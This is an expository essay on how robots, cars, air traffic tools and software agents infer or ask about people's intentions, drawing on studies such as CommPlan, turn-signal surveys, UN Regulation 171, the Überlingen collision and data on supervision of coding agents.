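In a POMDP, a question is another action. It doesn't repair anything, but it changes the program's belief and may lead to a better choice later. The program compares the expected total reward of asking with that of moving, waiting or saying something else, and so applies the rule for when to ask over a whole sequence of decisions.

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) describes a program called CommPlan that used this method. A person and a robot arm prepared four meals together. The person made and wrapped sandwiches while the robot poured juice into cups. They shared workstations but could not use the same one at the same time. The robot could ask where the person was going, say what it was about to do, ask the person to make the next sandwich at a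 particular station, or stay silent.

CommPlan needed a model of how people move between stations, which Unhelkar and colleagues built from 12 recordings of three people doing the task without communication. They had no recordings of people talking with the robot, so they added assumptions about how people respond to messages. For example, they assumed that a person would answer 90 percent of questions and that the robot would receive a correct answer in 90 percent of those cases.

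They also made the robot pay for speaking. If t is the time since its last message, the cost during the first three seconds is

15^(1 − t/3)

The team would lose 15 points for a second message sent immediately after the first, about 4 points if it was sent after a second and a half, and 1 point from three seconds onwards. The team also lost points for every moment the task continued and for collisions. If the robot announced an action and failed to carry it out, it lost further points.

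The program had to consider about 31 million possible states and choose among 13 actions every 0.3 seconds. It managed this by planning from its current belief during the task, so it did not have to work out a response to every state in advance.

Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. One was silent. Another followed hand-written rules, such as asking when no destination had a probability of at least 35 percent. The third used CommPlan to choose its messages. All three used the same model of how people behave without communication.

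| Robot | Average team score | Average completion time | Average number of robot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |

Teams scored significantly higher with CommPlan than with either of the other robots. They also finished sooner on average, but the time differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Participants' ratings did not differ significantly either.

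The silent robot also predicted where people would go, so the comparison with it shows that well-chosen messages can improve on prediction alone. The robot with hand-written rules sent only one message fewer than CommPlan on average but had the lowest score, so the timing and content of messages probably mattered more than their number. Better rules might have narrowed the gap, though.

The experiment provides less evidence about the value of asking. The averages combine questions with requests and announcements, and some of the improvement may have come from the robot telling people what to do. In a session that Unhelkar and colleagues described, the robot began by asking the person to make the next sandwich at the second station, which avoided a conflict without the robot needing to know the person's plan. The experiment also didn't include a robot that relied entirely on people's stated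 plans, so it can't show whether combining prediction with dialogue is better than dialogue alone.

### How many messages can a team do without?

Unhelkar and Shah had earlier weighed benefits against drawbacks in a similar way to reduce communication in simulated rescue teams. *Enabling human-robot rescue teams* (Hardesty, 2016) describes three ways each agent could handle new information, such as a blocked passage: ignore it, use it without telling the others, or use it and broadcast it. Broadcasting had a drawback, but so did using the information privately, because it made the agent's actions harder for the others to predict.

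In over 300 simulations, the system reduced communication by 60 percent. A version that allowed extensive communication completed tasks at a rate 2 to 10 percent higher. So most of the messages added fairly little, although a 10 percent difference could matter in a rescue.

No people took part in these simulations. The trade might be better for a human team, since people take longer than computers to read and answer messages. If removing 30 of the 50 messages in a ten-minute task made the rest of the work take a minute longer, the team would still save time as long as each message took a person more than two seconds to handle. But a person may rely on messages that a computer could do without. Each simulated agent kept track of what the others probably knew, which would be difficult for someone in the middle of a rescue.

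### Rules of etiquette

A computer can ask a useful question in a way that makes the operator's work harder. Miller's *Rules of Etiquette* proposed ten rules for systems that adapt to their users, based partly on how people behave in conversation. Several apply directly to prediction and questions:

- Make many correct moves for every error.
- Make errors very easy to override.
- Let the user say when the system is wrong, then get out of the way.
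- Don't make the same mistake twice.
- Don't tell users what they already know.

Miller presented the list as a starting point for discussion and did not test it. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate put a related idea into practice. Pilots and engineers rated the importance of different kinds of good behaviour, and the system used these ratings when choosing a display. For example, a display lost points for putting information where the pilot didn't expect it, so the system chose such a display only when the benefit was large enough.

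Parasuraman and Miller tested the effect of etiquette in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004). Sixteen people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer helped them diagnose engine faults. A patient version of the computer gave a five-second warning before offering advice, kept quiet if the person was already making the recommended check, and waited for them to finish before suggesting another. An impatient version interrupted without warning and urged people on to the next step. The advice was right for either 60% or 80% of faults.

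Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with the patient version at both levels of reliability. They did almost as well with patient but less reliable advice as with impatient but more reliable advice. They also trusted the patient version more. The experiment was small, and the computer gave advice rather than asking about people's plans. Still, it suggests that timing messages well could help as much as a substantial improvement in accuracy.

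The harm may have come from particular kinds of interruption. In a further test, the computer gave only general reminders to check the engines. Interrupting made no significant difference to performance or trust, though the test had only four people, too few to rule out an effect. Parasuraman and Miller thought that people could ignore these reminders more easily than specific instructions to do what they were already doing. Their explanation fits the rule about not repeating what the user knows. In the sheet metal plant, a computer that can detect that the operator is repairing the press shouldn't ask whether they plan to repair it.

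Timing rules can also depend on the stage of the work. Modern airliners suppress minor warnings during takeoff and landing to avoid distracting the pilots. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* recommends short messages while people are carrying out a task, especially under time pressure, and more detail about plans and uncertainty while they are preparing for it. A plant computer could therefore discuss the day's priorities with the operator before the shift and limit each question to a single choice during a breakdown.

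### When people stop reading the questions

The main objection to asking for confirmation is that operators may start approving requests without reading them. This can be a sensible response to a badly designed system. Suppose reading a request takes four seconds longer than just pressing "yes", and one request in 100 is wrong. The operator then spends 400 extra seconds reading to catch one error. If the error would waste only 60 seconds, they are better off not reading.

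Asking for confirmation is more worthwhile when an error could waste an hour, but the operator may still approve the request out of habit. Someone who has approved 99 harmless requests may press "yes" again when the computer is about to start a machine that a colleague is cleaning. This is a reason to reserve confirmation for serious actions and to make those requests look different. The computer could also require the operator to enter the machine's name, which takes longer than pressing "yes" but makes the operator think about which machine the action will affect.

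In related research on alarms, Parasuraman and Miller noted that many pilots stopped using early versions of an aircraft collision warning system because they thought it gave too many alarms. Confirmation requests carry a somewhat different danger. A pilot who ignores a correct alarm misses a warning, but an operator who approves a wrong request without checking it lets the computer act on it. The record will also show that the operator agreed, which may make the error look like a deliberate decision.

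Requests can also pile up. In the simple queueing model from the discussion of messages, if a six-second question arrives every 30 seconds, the average time from arrival to answer is 7.5 seconds. If one arrives every eight seconds, the average is 24 seconds, even if the operator does nothing else. By then, the operator may have already reached the press, making the answer useless. Several failures at once are likely to produce more questions, because they give the operator more choices and make the next action harder to predict.

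CommPlan's penalty for speaking limits this problem by discouraging messages in quick succession. But the penalty depends only on the time since the robot's last message, so it is the same whether the person is struggling with a difficult repair or waiting for something to do. A designer could add an estimate of workload, but the robot would then ask fewer questions when its predictions were least reliable.

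The computer therefore needs a safe option when it can't ask or doesn't get an answer. If it can't predict whether the operator will go to the press or the cutter, it can repair the drill. If every available repair might conflict with the operator's plan, it can wait for a set time and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. It should not take a serious action, such as starting a machine that someone may be cleaning, until the operator answers.

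## How do cars, air traffic control and software agents learn what people intend?

Drivers and air traffic controllers already announce many of their plans, but mostly to other people. A driver signals to nearby traffic, and a controller gives instructions to pilots. The car's computer can read the turn signal directly, but a control centre's computer usually can't use a spoken instruction until the controller also enters it. People tell software agents what they want directly, but their first message often leaves out much of the information the agent needs.

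### How often drivers signal

Signalling a lane change takes one small movement of the hand, about as little effort as stating a plan can take, yet drivers often signal too late to give much warning or not at all. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, analysed 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden. Drivers signalled before they started to move across in 59.9 percent of cases, only after they had started in 32.9 percent, and not at all in 7.2 percent. A computer that relied on the signal alone would detect it in about 93 percent of lane changes, but would have advance notice of only about 60 percent.

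These drivers may have been more careful than most. Eleven professional test drivers made nearly 40 percent of the lane changes, and the other drivers came from within the company. Earlier studies, which Jokhio and colleagues reviewed, mostly found lower rates:

| Setting | Lane changes with a signal |
|---|---|
| Ohio, with an observer beside the driver | 92% |
| Ohio, with drivers unaware that anyone was counting | 52% |
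| Virginia, without an observer | 44% |
| Michigan, during a field test of safety technology | about 70% |
| Beijing to Baoding, normal driving | about 40% |
| Baoding to Beijing, after a request to signal first | about 65% |

The last two rows describe the same 12 drivers, who failed to signal about a third of the time even though the researchers had just asked them to. Reminding people to state their plans may therefore help without solving the problem.

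The 52 percent comes from Richard Ponziani's *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012), a study of 12,000 vehicles. The study also found that one driver in four failed to signal a turn, according to Fox Business' *Half of drivers don't use turn signals*. *2012 Field Study Measures Turn Signal Use* reports that Ponziani sells automatic turn-signal technology, but his figure for lane changes is well within the range of the other studies.

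Drivers may be least likely to signal when others most need the warning. A report for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, examined 135 lane-change crashes and near-crashes from a study of people driving their own cars. Drivers had signalled in 85 percent of planned moves to the left but only 24 percent of unplanned ones, made to avoid hitting something ahead. The rates may not apply to ordinary driving, since the sample included only crashes and near-crashes. But the difference fits the earlier point that people tend to stop sending messages when something urgent happens.

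### Telling a lane change from a drift

A lane-departure system takes the turn signal as a statement of intent. If the car crosses a lane marking while the signal is off, the system treats the crossing as accidental and sounds a warning or steers the car back, even if the driver meant to change lanes.

At the Gothenburg rates, between 7 and 40 percent of intended lane changes would trigger an unnecessary warning, depending on how many of the late signals came on before the car reached the marking. If a driver makes 50 intended lane changes for every accidental drift, the system would give between 4 and 20 unnecessary warnings for each useful one. The driver may respond by signalling more reliably, which helps others nearby, or by switching the system off.

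The computer can instead try to predict lane changes from how the car moves. Jokhio and colleagues described a car's movement towards the lane marking as implicit communication and the turn signal as explicit communication. They counted a lane change as starting when the car moved sideways at 0.15 metres per second or came within 5 centimetres of the marking. They had already identified the lane changes in the recordings, so they needed these thresholds only to time the start.

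A computer that predicts lane changes from a car's sideways speed alone will make either many false predictions or late ones, depending on the threshold its designer chooses. In driving unaffected by other vehicles, sideways speed exceeded 0.17 metres per second about 10 percent of the time, so a threshold of 0.15 would produce false predictions throughout an ordinary journey. When Jokhio and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.20 and above, some cars had already crossed the lane marking by the time the lane change was predicted.

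Steering and gaze can help a car detect a lane change early. The driver turns the wheel before the car has travelled far sideways, and drivers usually check a mirror or look over a shoulder before changing lanes. Researchers in another study for NHTSA analysed eye glances together with signals, steering and braking, and used the results to recommend when collision-avoidance systems should activate.

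Suppose a car approaches a lane marking without signaling, and 90 percent of such approaches are intended. Drivers check the mirror before 80 percent of intended lane changes but before only 10 percent of drifts. If the camera detects a mirror check, the chance of a drift falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If it detects none, the chance rises to 33 percent. The computer could stay quiet in the first case and warn in the second. The riskiest error would occur when a tired driver happens to glance at the mirror while drifting, because the computer would suppress a warning that the driver needs.

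As with Revesman's model, overall accuracy can mislead, because drivers spend most of their time staying in lane. Suppose a driver changes lanes once every five minutes and the computer makes a prediction every five seconds. It predicts 90 percent of the lane changes and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other intervals. Only 23 percent of the lane changes it predicts would happen. To compare predictors, a designer needs to know how many false alarms each one raises per hour and how many seconds ahead its correct predictions come.

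Traffic can also help to predict what a driver will do. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, distinguished mandatory changes in behaviour, such as slowing when traffic ahead slows, from discretionary ones, such as deciding to overtake after following a lorry for a long time. A computer that monitors the road can often detect the reason for a mandatory change, but it usually has less evidence of the reason for a discretionary one. This suggests that prediction and signalling could complement each other fairly well, since drivers in the near-crash study rarely signalled the moves that traffic forced on them.

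Goodrich and Boer also proposed using drivers' mental models as templates for automation. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, would then slow down when and how a driver would expect. Unlike lane-change prediction, this helps the driver predict the car.

Drivers can also signal what they want through their normal control movements, without sending a separate message. BMW Group describes a system that lets the driver adjust what the car does by lightly steering or braking, without switching the assistance off. The computer still has to infer whether a light touch on the wheel is a request or an accident.

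### When silence means no, and when it means yes

Cars that can change lanes themselves need rules about how much say the driver has. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. It distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre | The driver's part | If the driver does not respond |
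|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it | Nothing happens |
| Driver-confirmed | Approves the car's proposal | The car does not start it |
| System-initiated | Receives notice with enough time to react | The car goes ahead |

In each case, the car must not start a manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged. For a confirmed manoeuvre, it must show a visual request and allow enough time for an answer. Because an approval can go out of date, the car must not start even after the driver agrees if the target lane is blocked or the reason for the manoeuvre no longer exists.

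The second and third kinds differ in what the car does when the driver doesn't respond. If a driver misses a request to confirm an overtaking manoeuvre, the car stays behind the lorry and the driver loses some time. If the driver misses the notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car overtakes anyway. This saves the driver from answering, but a driver who doesn't object may not have seen the notice, just as a displayed prediction may go uncorrected because nobody noticed it.

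The original version of the regulation left the specific requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres blank. A first series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). According to the proposal's summary, it introduced provisions for these manoeuvres and for omitting requests that the driver hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). A second series extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways, and to periods when the car is not asking the driver to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). Countries that apply the agreement adopted this second series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*).

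The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, opposed this extension. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers may take their hands off the wheel during such manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere. ETSC argues in its *Briefing* (2026) that drivers have little or no opportunity to override the car at junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. Reaction time supports this concern, because at 50 kilometres an hour a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before acting, and the crossing may be closer than that.

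The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead. ETSC objects that people can look at the road while thinking about something else. According to the regulation's own introduction, current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. The remaining disagreement is over whether checking where the driver looks is enough to treat silence as consent.

There was also little evidence to settle the argument. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were sufficiently safe, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the task force replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in earlier ones. This explains why the rules kept changing, but not whether anyone had shown the earlier versions to be safe enough. Norway also thought that the extensions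 might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, in which the system does all the driving.

EU member states may soon vote on Tesla's assisted driving system, formerly "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", possibly on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### What happens when a controller does not enter a clearance

Air traffic controllers state a plan whenever they clear an aircraft to climb, descend or turn. The pilot reads the clearance back, so pilot and controller both know what should happen next. A conflict-detection tool receives the clearance only if the controller enters it or sends it through a system the tool can read.

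Such a tool takes each aircraft's position from radar, and its route and cleared altitude from the flight plan and the controller's entries. It calculates where each aircraft should be over roughly the next 20 minutes and looks for pairs that will come too close. On many high-altitude routes, too close means within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet, and another is approaching from the opposite direction at 34,000. The controller clears the first to climb to 35,000 but forgets to enter the new altitude in the tool. The tool calculates that the two will pass safely, 1,000 feet apart, and gives no warning. If each aircraft flies at 450 knots, they close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so a warning ten minutes ahead would come when they were 150 miles apart. Control centres also have a short-term alert, which typically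 projects current movements about two minutes ahead. It would warn the controller when the aircraft were only 30 miles apart.

The opposite error is less dangerous but may happen repeatedly. If the controller resolves a conflict by turning one aircraft but doesn't record the turn, the tool may keep warning about a conflict that no longer exists. The controller then has to remember which warnings are out of date, and may eventually start to dismiss warnings without checking them.

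Entering a clearance takes time away from watching the traffic. To use invented figures, a controller who gives three clearances a minute and takes four seconds to enter each one spends a fifth of the time on entry. The real burden depends on what the entry replaces. Controllers who work with paper strips write most clearances down anyway, so an electronic strip that also updates the tool may add little work, but typing the same clearance into a separate program is harder to justify.

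The tool can infer some of what the controller has left out by comparing each aircraft's radar track with the expected path and flagging any large difference. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute will be 300 feet above its expected altitude after 12 seconds. This shows that the plan has changed, but not whether the aircraft will stop at 34,000 feet or 35,000. The tool also can't tell from the climb alone whether the controller forgot an entry or the pilot misunderstood the clearance. It detects a mismatch, as the CATS program did with unexpected crew actions, but a person has to find the cause.

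Many aircraft also transmit the altitude the crew has selected on the autopilot. This is better evidence of the pilot's intention than the climb itself, because the crew normally selects the altitude before the aircraft begins to climb. If the controller's system shows a clearance to 35,000 feet and the crew has selected 36,000, the system can alert the controller while there is still time to ask the crew. The pilot sends no extra message, since setting the autopilot is already part of the job. The selected altitude is less informative during a programmed descent, because the flight computer may level the aircraft off at intermediate altitudes.

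A *data link* sends clearances as text, so the controller enters each message only once, and it goes to both the pilot and the conflict-detection tool. But pilots can take longer to answer text than speech, so controllers still use the radio for urgent instructions, which they may have the least time to enter into the tool afterwards.

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows how little time may remain when a system is wrong about what people will do. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude. Their collision-avoidance devices coordinated their advice on the assumption that both crews would follow it. The controller, who could not see this advice, told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the Tupolev's device advised its crew to climb, and the Boeing's advised its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller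 and the Boeing's followed their device, so both aircraft descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

The devices' plan would have worked if both crews had followed it, and the controller's instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But the controller did not know what the devices had advised, and the devices did not take the controller's instruction into account.

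A researcher could measure how often clearance entry fails at a particular centre by matching recordings of radio calls with the log of entries. They should report busy and quiet periods separately, because a good overall average could hide frequent omissions in heavy traffic.

### Asking before the work starts

A person gives a software agent a goal and lets it work out the details. If the request omits something important, the agent can ask about it or guess. Most experiments on clarifying questions concern this first exchange, so they test how well an agent answers a request, not how a person supervises it afterwards.

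An agent's first difficulty is recognising that its instructions are incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave agents programming tasks with information removed and found that models struggled to distinguish these from complete instructions. An agent that can't tell the difference will either ask about requests that are already clear or guess when it should ask. The models tested are now well behind the best available, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens today.

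One solution is to have a separate program decide when to ask. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) used a small language model to classify each programming request as clear or too vague. Clear requests went straight to a module that wrote the code. For vague ones, a second model wrote questions, any of which the user could skip. The program then checked the request again with the answers included. This keeps the agent from questioning people about clear requests, but a request can be vague in ways that hardly affect the result, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask, as with the plant computer.

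*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) instead trained the code-writing model to ask the questions itself. One example problem was to write a program that increments numbers, without specifying by how much. The researchers assumed that users would answer correctly, which makes the value of asking easier to measure but leaves out wrong answers, one of the main risks of asking.

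*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined how important the missing information was and whether a user could supply it. The researchers used 700 incomplete programming tasks and Shapley value analysis, which adds each type of information to many combinations of the others and averages the difference it makes to success. Their agent had one chance to ask before it started. Considering whether the user can answer is a useful addition, because someone who reports a broken website can probably describe what they clicked but may not know which file contains the fault.

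*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding of these tests, used 100 tasks built from software projects on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client over unlimited rounds, and then wrote the software without further help. In a separate run from the same starting point, it answered questions about the requirements, so the researchers could distinguish a misunderstanding from a programming failure.

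Nine models delivered software that passed every test in 39 to 67 percent of tasks, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate and the highest score for understanding the requirements, 87.5 percent. Across the models, the two scores correlated closely (0.89). Better questions may lead to better software, but a more capable model would probably score higher on both even if its questions made no difference. With only nine models, the correlation can't separate these explanations.

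The simulated clients were also unusually helpful. They had the complete requirements, and another program checked each reply for accuracy before the agent received it. Real clients forget things, contradict themselves and change their minds. In the original Upwork conversations that contained later requirements, an average of 69 percent of those requirements appeared in the first quarter. Asking early could therefore uncover many of them, but the rest came up later, and some clients may not have known about those at the start.

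### Supervising an agent at work

A user can approve each of an agent's actions in advance, or let it work and interrupt if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Its observations come from real work, so they are more relevant to a parallel human-computer system than the tests of clarifying questions.

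New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users could also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. The data include when people interrupted but not how many errors they missed.

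The agent also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 of the agent's stops and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
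| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most clarification experiments study vague requests, but these accounted for only 13 percent of the agent's stops. A model that did well in those experiments could still be poor at deciding when to offer a choice or seek approval. Missing context and corrections accounted for 32 percent of users' interruptions and changed requirements for 5 percent, so users seem to have interrupted more often because the agent lacked information or had gone wrong than because they had changed their plans.

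These figures come from Anthropic, the agent's developer, cover one product, and don't measure whether the questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at how people and a coding agent divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to an average of about ten actions by the agent. This resembles calling a play, in which a person chooses the plan and leaves most of the details to whoever carries it out.

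The agent took about five actions per message from users whom the classifier rated as novices at the task, and about twelve per message from those it rated as experts. Novices' sessions met the study's strictest definition of success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Experts may give instructions that leave the agent less to guess. However, the classifier used precise instructions as one sign of expertise, so the link between expertise and precise instructions is partly built into the measure.

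Whether an agent should stop to ask depends on how long it would otherwise work on a wrong guess. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent lasted over 45 minutes. If a wrong guess wastes the whole turn and a question takes the user 20 seconds, asking before a 45-second turn saves time on average only when the agent is less than 56 percent sure of its guess. Before a 45-minute turn, even a question that takes a full minute saves time on average unless the agent is at least 98 percent sure.

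This treats the agent's time and the user's as equally valuable. A user who does other work during those 45 minutes may lose only the few minutes it takes to notice and explain the mistake. But an agent that asks just after the user has gone to lunch may wait an hour for an answer. It can avoid some of this delay by asking before the user leaves, or by working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

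### How the three compare

| | Cars | Air traffic control | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stating a plan | One movement of the hand | An entry for each clearance, often in addition to a radio call | A written request, and sometimes several rounds of questions |
| Cost of an error | Usually an unnecessary warning, at worst a crash | A false or missing warning, at worst a collision | Usually wasted work, sometimes an action that nobody can undo |
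| Time to correct it | Often a second or two | Several minutes with a correct entry, perhaps two without | From seconds to hours |

Drivers are not the most reliable of the three groups at stating their plans, even though signalling takes the least effort. They may omit signals partly because the benefit goes mostly to other people. A driver can usually change lanes without signalling, but someone who gives an agent no instructions gets no work from it. In some cars with automatic lane changing, drivers have a similar reason to signal, because the turn signal also starts the manoeuvre. A data link gives controllers such a reason too, because any clearance they send to the pilot through it also goes to the computer.

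The time available to correct a guess affects how a system can safely use it. A car that wrongly predicts a driver's intention at a junction may have no time to ask the driver or let them object, so a wrong guess should lead to something harmless, such as staying in lane. A conflict-detection tool has time to ask about a mismatch if it detects one early. A software agent can often make a guess, show the result and let the user reject it.

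That last approach works only for reversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by software agents, 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly, a chain of ten actions would have about an 8 percent chance of including one. An agent can therefore act on guesses most of the time, but it needs to recognise the few actions that the user can't undo.
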